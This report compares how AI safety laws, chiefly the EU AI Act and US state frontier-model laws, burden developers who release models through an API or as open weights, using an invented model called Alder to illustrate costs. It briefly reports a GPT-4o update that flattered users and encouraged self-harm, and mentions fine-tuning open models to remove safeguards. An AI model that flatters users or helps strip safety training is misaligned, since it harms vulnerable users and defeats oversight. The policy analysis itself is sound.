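# How safety compliance burdens shape the choice between API access and open weights

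## What are the ways to release a model, and what does it mean to comply?

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models keep them on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download. Safety laws attach duties to this choice. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, document how it trained the model, and report serious incidents after release. These duties take time and money, and how much can depend on the form of release. They can therefore affect whether a developer releases a model, in which countries, and in what form. The question is how strong this effect is, and whether it lets public authorities see more or less of what AI models do.

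### Forms of release

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, so it matters a great deal who holds them.

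Suppose a company has trained a language model called Alder, and a hospital in Lyon wants to use it to summarise doctors' letters. If the company sells Alder as a closed product, it keeps the weights and builds an application where hospital staff paste in letters and read the summaries. Under API (application programming interface) access, the company also keeps the weights, but the hospital's own software sends requests to the company's servers and receives the answers, so the hospital can build Alder into its records system. If the company releases Alder with open weights, the hospital downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, so the letters never leave the building. The hospital can also fine-tune Alder (train it further) on French medical text.

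Large models need expensive hardware, however, which the hospital may not have. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, therefore distinguishes between a model that is available and one that people can use in practice. The hospital could instead send its letters to the servers of a host, a company other than the developer that runs a model and sells or offers access to it. The law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for business clients, that such companies may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls. A hospital that runs Alder itself has to arrange access controls, monitoring and content safeguards on its own. Some hosts download open weights without asking anyone, while others run a closed model under a contract with its developer. A website that only stores the files for download is not a host,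 because it does not run the model.

### What the developer can still do afterwards

The forms differ most in what they leave in the developer's hands once people are using the model.

| Form of release | Log use | Add filters | Update | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed product | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| API access | Yes, though only the requests are visible | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
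| Host under contract | As far as the contract allows | As far as the contract allows | With the host's cooperation | By ending the contract |
| Open weights | No | Users can remove them | Users may keep the old version | Existing copies remain |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last column. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights later that year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

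Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, so anyone who runs the model can leave them off. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model itself, but further training can undo that change. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open models, so it is hardly an argument against openness. A developer that does not yet know how a new law will apply to it therefore keeps more options by starting with API access.

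The difference is smaller in practice than in the table. Closed developers have only a limited view of what their customers build, as Tse and colleagues concede, and closed weights can leak. Open developers can reduce risk before release by removing hazardous material from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as up to ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training, although it may remove some of the model's useful abilities. Download sites can also take files down, which stops many casual users but not a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere.

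### A scale of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways to release a model on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. "Hosted" here means a closed application that runs on the developer's own servers. As release becomes more open, outsiders can study and audit the model more, and the developer can control it less. API access lets the developer track users, limit how many requests each one makes, and cut off those who break the rules, while still allowing outsiders to do some research.

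Some releases move along the scale over time. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied the risks in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer can also restrict downloads to approved researchers. Solaiman considers this a real but unreliable barrier, since an approved researcher can pass the files on.

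A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, whatever the licence says. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which is usually an overstatement. The *Open Source AI Definition*, published by the Open Source Initiative, a body that approves open source software licences, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. They must also receive the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative argues elsewhere that outsiders who have only the weights cannot replicate the training or find out where a bias entered.

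*G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026), from the G7's digital ministers, proposes four tiers of openness. The top two, both called open source, require the training code and differ in how much of the training data the developer must share. The third, "Open Weights AI", requires the weights and the code for running them under an unrestricted licence. The fourth, "Weights Available AI", lets the licence limit commercial use, certain applications or certain places. In everyday use, "open weights" covers both of these lower tiers. Soon after the scheme appeared, the analyst firm RedMonk applied it to 68 prominent models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as "Open Weights" and 20 as "Weights Available". None qualified as open source, though a few less competitive models outside the sample would have.

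The labels have legal consequences. The open-source exemption in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, excuses some freely licensed models from certain paperwork. Osborne (2025) stresses in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that a model qualifies only if its licence lets users freely access, use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer doesn't charge for it. If the company behind Alder publishes the weights but forbids commercial use, it gives up control over the model and may still have to do the paperwork.

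### The parts of a compliance burden

A compliance burden is the money, staff time, delay and legal risk that a safety rule imposes on a developer. The OECD's *Regulatory Compliance Cost Assessment Guidance* (2014) separates the cost of supplying information to authorities or third parties from "substantive" costs, such as the labour, equipment and outside services a firm needs to meet a rule. For AI models, it helps to divide the burden further, into four parts.

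Evaluation before release tests what the model can do and how it might cause harm. For instance, staff or outside specialists may try to get Alder to help with a cyberattack. A developer planning to release open weights has reason to test more, because it should also learn what Alder can do after someone removes the safeguards. Testing also delays the launch.

Documentation covers the records of training, testing and known limits that a developer writes for authorities, customers or the public. Much of it is the same whoever runs the model. It counts as a cost even if no official reads it, because the OECD's scheme also treats a duty to have information ready for inspection as an information obligation.

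Duties after release include watching for misuse, reporting serious incidents and correcting faults. The form of release affects these duties most obviously. Under API access, the company can search its logs, install a filter and replace the model overnight. With open weights, the company learns of an incident only if somebody reports it, and it can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

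Legal risk consists of possible fines, lawsuits or an order to withdraw the model, along with legal fees and uncertainty about how an authority will interpret the rule. It is the hardest part of the compliance burden to quantify. A developer may fear an unclear duty more than an expensive one, particularly if the duty could extend to copies of the model that the developer no longer controls.

Some of these costs, such as those of pre-release tests and most documents, are fixed. The developer pays them once per model, however many people use it. Variable costs, such as those of reviewing logs and answering complaints, grow with use. The distinction affects a rule's relative burden, which is its cost under open weights minus its cost under API access.

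Suppose, with invented figures, that Alder pays €2 million for tests and documents under either form of release. Open weights require another €1 million of tests on tampered versions, while API access adds €1 per thousand requests for monitoring and incident handling. With 500 million requests, the company pays €2.5 million under API access and €3 million under open weights, so the relative burden is €0.5 million and the rule favours API access. With 10 billion requests, API access costs €12 million and open weights still cost €3 million, so the relative burden is minus €9 million and the rule favours open weights.

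That calculation leaves out revenue. Each API request earns money that can pay for monitoring, whereas a free download earns nothing directly, so the company may find open release harder to fund even though its compliance bill is smaller. The calculation also assumes that the law does not hold the company responsible for what happens on other people's machines. If it does, the company must do monitoring that it has no means of carrying out, and the apparent saving becomes a legal risk. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split mathematically. There, the cost of documenting and releasing a model rises with openness, the cost of running it falls, and a regulatory charge applies only to models too closed to count as open source. Such a rule pushes developers towards openness, so whether compliance burdens favour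 API access or open weights depends on how lawmakers write the rule.

Fixed costs also affect who can afford to comply. A €2 million bill is trivial for a company with billions in sales but may bankrupt a start-up. The OECD's *Regulating in a Fast Changing and Complex World* holds that fixed regulatory costs fall disproportionately on new and small firms. But Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* found that the share of wages spent on compliance tasks was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47% above the share at the smallest firms and 18% above that at the largest. Lighter rules for small firms and uneven enforcement may explain the pattern, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. The figures suggest that the firms under most strain may be those just big enough to lose their exemptions. However,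 they describe businesses in general, and AI developers are unusual in that a small team can release a model with a very large reach.

### How a developer might respond

A developer facing such a burden may comply and release the model as planned, or it may shelve the model. It can also change how or where it releases the model. It can keep the weights closed and offer the model only through a product or its own API, where it keeps the controls it needs to meet duties that apply after release. It can publish the weights but use a licence term or an access block to keep the model out of a named jurisdiction (market exclusion). Or it can let hosts run the model, hoping that some of the duties and most of the variable costs will pass to them.

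Companies sell API access because it earns money, restrict licences to hold off competitors, and use hosts to reach customers they could not serve alone, so none of these choices is proof that regulation was the cause. Attributing a release decision to compliance burdens requires evidence that the developer would have chosen differently without the rule, such as a change that coincides with a new duty or a difference between regulated and unregulated markets.

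Evidence of that kind is scarce for AI, where the rules are new, so people often turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Since May 2018 it has applied to organisations anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. These organisations need a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data, and they must keep records, answer requests to see or delete data, and report most data breaches to an authority within 72 hours. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the law took effect across the EU on a single day, economists could compare markets before and after, and some found that large firms gained ground on small ones. Several American newspapers checked where their visitors were and blocked European readers rather than comply, an early case of market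 exclusion. A developer that publishes weights cannot exclude a region this way because it has no control over where the copies go.

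## Which safety duties attach to each form of release?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, whether or not it charges for the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include API access, a download from a public repository, a copy on a customer's own machines and a chatbot on a website. A model that never leaves the company can also count if the company needs it to provide a service to others. Keeping Alder's weights private therefore does not exempt the company behind it from the Act.

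Alder's developer cannot avoid the Act's duties by giving the weights away either. A developer that uploads weights to somebody else's repository is still the provider, the person or body that the Act holds responsible for the model, even if it is based outside the EU, unless it has clearly ruled out use there. The form of release matters mainly because of the open-source exemption. Whether Alder qualifies depends on how much computing power was used to train it, what its licence permits and how the company makes money from it.

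### Two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many different systems. Developers cannot measure this directly, so the Commission added a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written prompt. But a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computing power was used to train it, and an unusually versatile model can qualify even if it falls below the threshold.

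Developers commonly estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose Alder has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 63 times the indicative threshold. A larger version, Alder Max, has 400 billion parameters and took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train on the same data.

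If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and so treats it as a systemic-risk model. Alder Max exceeds this threshold, but Alder does not. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can learn this before training starts, because developers plan their computing power in advance.

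The company may use benchmark results to argue that Alder Max is not among the most advanced models. It must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold may change, because the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

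The rules for counting operations matter to developers of open weights. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can produce a capable model with relatively little computing power. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the computing power it uses to generate training data, unless that data is publicly accessible, but not the computing power used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than its operation count suggests and still fall below 10^25. It would then be a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designated it as one.

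### What every provider owes

Article 53 of the Act contains four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces as the law stood in July 2026. The provider must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The file also covers the model's architecture, data, computing power and energy use, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must give the file to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, or to national authorities if they ask for it.

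The provider must also give information about the model, without waiting for a request, to firms that build it into their own systems. For example, a software company that uses Alder in a product for hospitals needs to know what Alder can and cannot do, partly so that it can meet its own duties under the Act.

The other two duties concern training data. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law that includes detecting and respecting notices from rights holders who do not want their works used for text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

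Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. All providers must cooperate with the authorities.

These duties continue after release. The provider has to keep its documents up to date throughout the model's life, which the Commission interprets as starting with the main training run and including any further training by the same company. But the duties are mostly about documentation, so they fit open weights about as well as API access.

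Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document that sets out suitable measures. A provider that uses its own methods instead has to explain why they are adequate. The Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, so declining to sign can add to the compliance burden.

### What systemic-risk models add

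Article 55 applies to systemic-risk models on top of everything above. The European Commission lists four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from how people use the model;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay;
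- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The safety duties are worded the same way for every form of release, but the work they require differs. Incident reporting is harder with open weights, because the company has no logs to search or send to the AI Office. The duty to reduce risk also continues for as long as people use the model, and for published weights that period has no obvious end.

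Open weights make incident reporting and risk reduction harder to carry out, but they lighten security, another of the four duties, because published weights leave nothing to steal. The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident. A company that sells API access has to guard against such theft for as long as the weights remain secret, while a company that publishes them mainly has to do so until release.

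### The open-source exemption

Under the exemption, the provider of a qualifying model does not have to keep a technical file, give information to downstream firms, or appoint an EU representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and still has a general duty to cooperate with authorities. The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk category.

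According to the Commission, anyone can examine a model whose weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, so the Act treats it as already transparent and requires fewer documents. But the weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the two duties covering those matters still apply.

This reasoning is weak on one point, because the weights alone do not show how the developer trained and tested the model. The AI Office would learn this from the technical file, but the exemption removes the requirement to provide one, among others. An authority could run its own tests on a published model, but it would not know what the developer had tried and found.

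For systemic-risk models, the Commission states only that a free licence is not enough to exempt the provider. This is probably because the exemption rests on transparency, which does not make a dangerous model less dangerous. If Alder Max could help someone attack a power grid, publishing its weights would let researchers study the problem, but it would also let attackers use the model. An authority would want the test results whether or not the weights were published.

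The exemption also saves less than the list of lifted duties suggests. To qualify, a developer must publish information on the model's usage, including its types of input and output, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other systems. Much of this information would have gone to downstream firms anyway. The larger savings come from not having to prepare the technical file or, for a foreign developer, appoint a representative.

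The exemption does not cover the rest of the Act either. Article 25 deals with high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in areas such as medical devices and infrastructure. Anyone who supplies a component for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the supplier will give. The version of the article in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excuses suppliers of freely licensed tools and components from this duty, but explicitly excludes general-purpose AI models. A developer that publishes weights may not know who has put them into a high-risk system, so it is hard to see how the rule will work for open weights. The rule starts to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

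### Which licences qualify

If a licence leaves out any of the rights to access, use, modify or redistribute the model, the whole exemption falls away. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on passing on the model or its components;
- a requirement to obtain a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users;
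- a requirement to buy separate commercial licences for particular uses.

If Alder's licence requires any firm with more than 50 million monthly users to ask for permission, the model does not qualify for the exemption. The hospital in Lyon will never come near that number, so in practice it can use the model as freely as under a free licence, but the developer must still provide the full set of documents. User caps are meant to keep large competitors from profiting from the model, and the exemption gives developers a reason to drop them.

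Developers can impose some conditions and still qualify for the exemption. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions under the same terms. For security reasons, developers may also check who downloads the model, provided they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

Safety terms are harder to judge. In one place the Commission accepts no restrictions on use except those that protect attribution and sharing on the same terms, but in another it allows a licence to forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. A clause against building weapons would probably be accepted, but a clause against competing with the developer would not. The long acceptable-use policies that some companies attach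 to their models fall between these two cases, and developers cannot be sure whether the Commission would accept them.

### When a free model counts as paid

A model under a free licence can still lose the exemption if its developer charges for it indirectly. The Commission objects when users must pay to use the model, but not when the developer earns money from optional related services.

A developer that charges businesses but lets academics use the model for free is monetising it. So is one that makes users buy a support contract to get the model or keep it working. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as monetisation, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. Developers may offer optional support, extra tools and premium versions with advanced features if the model itself remains freely available. Transactions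 between microenterprises, the smallest class of business in EU law, do not count as monetisation.

Paid hosting counts as monetisation only when it is the sole way to reach the model. If people can use Alder only on the company's own platform, and the company charges them or shows them advertisements there, it has monetised the model. If the company also publishes the weights for free download, its paid API looks like an optional service alongside an open model, and the exemption should still apply.

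The Act lets a developer offer both API access and open weights. If the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the company can sell API access to Alder, publish the same weights under a free licence, and have to produce fewer documents than if it sold API access alone. However, rival hosts can then sell access to the model too.

All of this is the Commission's interpretation, set out in guidelines that do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that reads the exemption more broadly than the Commission does takes a legal risk.

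### Six releases compared

Suppose now that the company is Canadian, so it needs an EU representative unless the exemption applies. It considers three ways to release each model: through its API only, as open weights under a free licence without monetisation, or as open weights under a licence with a user cap.

| Model and release | Technical file | Information for downstream firms | Copyright policy | Training-data summary | EU representative | Notification and Article 55 duties |
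|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alder, free licence | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alder, user cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alder Max, API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alder Max, free licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alder Max, user cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Alder, the smaller model, is treated differently, and only when its weights are released under a free licence. On paper, that release carries a lighter burden than API access, but the developer gives up control over who uses the weights. Publishing Alder with a user cap brings the same duties as selling API access, without the control over the model that API access preserves.

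For Alder Max, the Act's wording treats all three forms of release alike. It can still place a lighter burden on API access, because incident reporting and risk reduction are harder with open weights. The form of release that the Act favours therefore changes at 10^25 operations.

Crossing that threshold also adds more duties for open developers. A company that moves from Alder to Alder Max under API access keeps its existing paperwork and adds notification and the Article 55 duties. A company that makes the same move under a free licence must add those duties and also write the technical file and the downstream information, and find a representative. It therefore has a stronger reason to keep its next open model just below the threshold, or to release the larger one only through its API.

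### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. According to the Commission's guidelines, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a small laboratory can be fined a much larger share of its turnover than a large one.

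Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain those models to undo past actions where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify any gaps that remain. An older open model can therefore lawfully lack documents that a newer one of the same size needs.

A recall order can end API access or remove a download page, but it does not reach copies that people have already saved.

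### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. It did not change the duties in Articles 53 to 55 or the open-source exemption. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it amended only a paragraph on codes of practice, removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. The Code of Practice therefore stays voluntary.

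The Omnibus changed who supervises the products that developers build on their own models. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. It may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income for each day of delay. National authorities still supervise several kinds of system, including those used in products under EU product-safety law, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

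The Regulation applies these powers to AI systems, although the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* presents them as powers over the providers of general-purpose models. If the company offers a chatbot built on Alder, the AI Office can inspect the company's offices in connection with the chatbot. If the hospital in Lyon builds its own tool on Alder, French authorities normally supervise that tool, whether the hospital downloaded the weights or uses the API. The new powers therefore make closed products more exposed to central inspection, but they don't cover a developer that only publishes weights or only sells API access.

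Another change refers to open releases directly. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems intended to generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. In explaining the ban, the European Union distinguishes between providers by how much control they keep. Those that run a platform or website may have to follow up and report cases of misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it distributed the system, for example as an open-source release.

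Under the wording of the new ban, a developer of an open image generator can argue that it did what was possible before release and cannot patch other people's copies. A provider of an open systemic-risk model would have to persuade the AI Office of the same thing without similar wording in Article 55 to rely on.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, a frontier-model law in force since January 2026, has no open-source exemption. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers both API access and downloads.

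Every such developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about serious risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and summarise the results of their assessments. The framework must describe how the developer secures its unreleased weights, but this duty does not cover weights that anyone can download.

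New York's RAISE Act also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

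Neither Alder nor Alder Max reaches 10^26 operations, so the California and New York duties would not apply to them under any form of release. In the EU, every duty in the table applies to Alder Max. A small laboratory that publishes modest models is outside the American rules but still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary in the EU.

In California, a laboratory that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million would owe the transparency report and the incident reports but not the framework. The revenue threshold indirectly favors open developers, because free downloads bring in no money and a laboratory that relies on them will reach $500 million later than one that sells API access to an equally capable model. However, few independent laboratories can pay for training on that scale without large revenues or wealthy investors, and a laboratory inside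 a big technology company gets no relief because its parent's revenue counts too.

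## What do evaluation and documentation cost, and does the form of release change the bill?

Testing and documenting a model of Alder's size would cost about €1 million, according to the most detailed estimate for general-purpose models. That is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, but a lot for a small laboratory. The estimate gives one figure for both API access and open weights, so finding the difference between them requires breaking the total into its components.

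### An estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act during the final negotiations. The draft would have required every developer of a large general model to test it with independent experts, document it and run a quality management system (a set of written procedures for checking the company's own work). These requirements applied to both API access and open-source releases. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, chose the strictest text under negotiation so that its figures would be closer to an upper limit.

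For internal tests, the group assumed five extra employees working for three months on San Francisco salaries. Two of them were researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest pay it found in a job advertisement. It assumed the work takes a third longer each time training compute grows tenfold. For external tests, it counted experts at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, staff time to support the testers, and a rising chance that the model fails and needs a second round of tests. It set documentation and the quality system at €360,000 for every model.

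| Training operations | Internal tests | External tests | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The compliance bill behaves almost like a fixed cost, growing by about 70% between the top and bottom rows while the investment grows 33-fold.

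The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules. However, its percentages are less reliable than its euro amounts because of what it counts as investment. It includes the full purchase price of the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model, and the same €41 million in wages, derived from OpenAI's accounts, for models of every size. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, its investment figure is €234 million, while the European Commission puts the training cost at tens of millions of euros. If the true cost is €50 million, compliance costs equal 2% of it.

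The final law also differs from the draft in requiring the prescribed tests only for systemic-risk models. Alder, with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, would therefore need documentation but not the testing that makes up more than half of its estimated €1 million cost. The estimate for Alder Max is too low in one respect, because it omits incident reporting, cybersecurity and monitoring after release.

### Figures borrowed from high-risk systems

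The €360,000 for documents and a quality system comes from a different part of the law. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, would cost €20,000 to €30,000. The think tank CEPS, which carried out the supporting study with two consultancies, estimated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a new quality system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and that a firm that already has one pays much less. The final Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to have such a system.

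The open-source exemption mainly saves a company the cost of the technical file. If the file for a general-purpose model costs about as much as the one for a high-risk system, publishing Alder under a free licence saves the company a few tens of thousands of euros, plus the fee for an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. A file on a general-purpose model is probably longer, but even five times the cost would be unlikely to determine how a company releases a model that cost millions to train.

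*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two larger, widely circulated claims, that the Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system and that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. CEPS had already objected to both uses of its work. The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which its study took to be a tenth of all AI systems, and only to firms that would otherwise do none of the required work. The €400,000 seems to be the highest cost of setting up a quality system plus a year's maintenance. Neither figure measures the cost of releasing a general-purpose model.

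More recently, the European Commission promised in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital rules, so it is too broad to help.

### What testing costs

Prices for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are easier to find. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks for AI agents, or roughly $4,400 per model. A single run is weak evidence because agents often succeed at a task once and fail the next time. On one benchmark, success can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed eight times in a row. Running all nine benchmarks eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

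Individual tests can be expensive too. *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes cutting such costs by predicting results early, puts the cost of one run of a software benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists. Developers run such tests dozens of times while building a model.

Even so, people cost more than computing. Eight runs of all nine benchmarks cost about a tenth of what The Future Society allows for internal staff. These benchmarks also measure skills such as programming and web browsing. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) point out in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that developers rely heavily on human experts to test whether a model could help a beginner make a pathogen. They add that a large firm can manage such tests, while a smaller one may find them prohibitive.

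A full outside audit involves more than running tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors need computing power, tools for inspecting logs and records, and technical support from the company. To offer more assurance, they also need deeper access, for example to the weights, internal risk assessments and staff. The €410,000 that The Future Society allowed for external testing of the largest models may be too low for an audit this broad, because it assumes 30 days of expert work per round.

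### Reporting and legal work

Estimates of paperwork vary so much that they show little more than its order of magnitude. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report to it every quarter. It expected this to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this by 15, the most companies the department thought might be affected, and gets 333 hours each. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

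The 333 hours would cost about $33,500 at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a Californian cost study that Rinehart cites. Industry groups called the official estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500, at least 17 times as much. The disagreement is hard to settle, because the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2018 that such estimates often rest on the personal judgement of staff and that internal reviews had missed large errors.

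The only figures for the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act are guesses by chatbots. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading language models how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the bill. They answered 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about $108,000 to $283,000 at the same wage, and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Legislators then amended the bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended law excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build on them, whereas the earlier bill extended to some models built on covered ones.

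None of these estimates isolates the cost of monitoring API traffic, investigating an incident or testing weights that somebody has altered, although these costs depend most on the form of release. We therefore have to reason about which form makes each one more expensive.

### Where the form of release matters

Documentation costs about the same whether a model is released through an API or as open weights. Castro, in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, argues that a single company faces the same compliance work whether its model is open or proprietary, but that a project built by many independent contributors may struggle. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) raised a similar objection to the US reporting plan, arguing that open-source projects do not fit ordinary ideas of ownership. If volunteers in ten countries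 each train part of a model, it is unclear who should keep the records and sign the report.

Castro is right about a single company's paperwork but not about the rest of its burden. The Act's preamble, which he reprints, says early notification is especially important for planned open releases because the necessary measures may be harder to carry out once a model is open.

If the company wants to publish the weights of Alder Max, the extra work starts before release. Its testers would train one copy on harmful questions and answers until it stops refusing, then repeat the tests for dangerous abilities. They would train another on specialist texts, for example in biology, to see whether it becomes more capable than the original. Each altered copy needs its own round of tests. If two researchers on the salary that The Future Society assumed spend three more months on this, their pay comes to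 about €212,000. Running the nine benchmarks eight times on each of five altered copies adds about $180,000. In this invented case, open release adds nearly €0.4 million to a bill of a little over €1 million.

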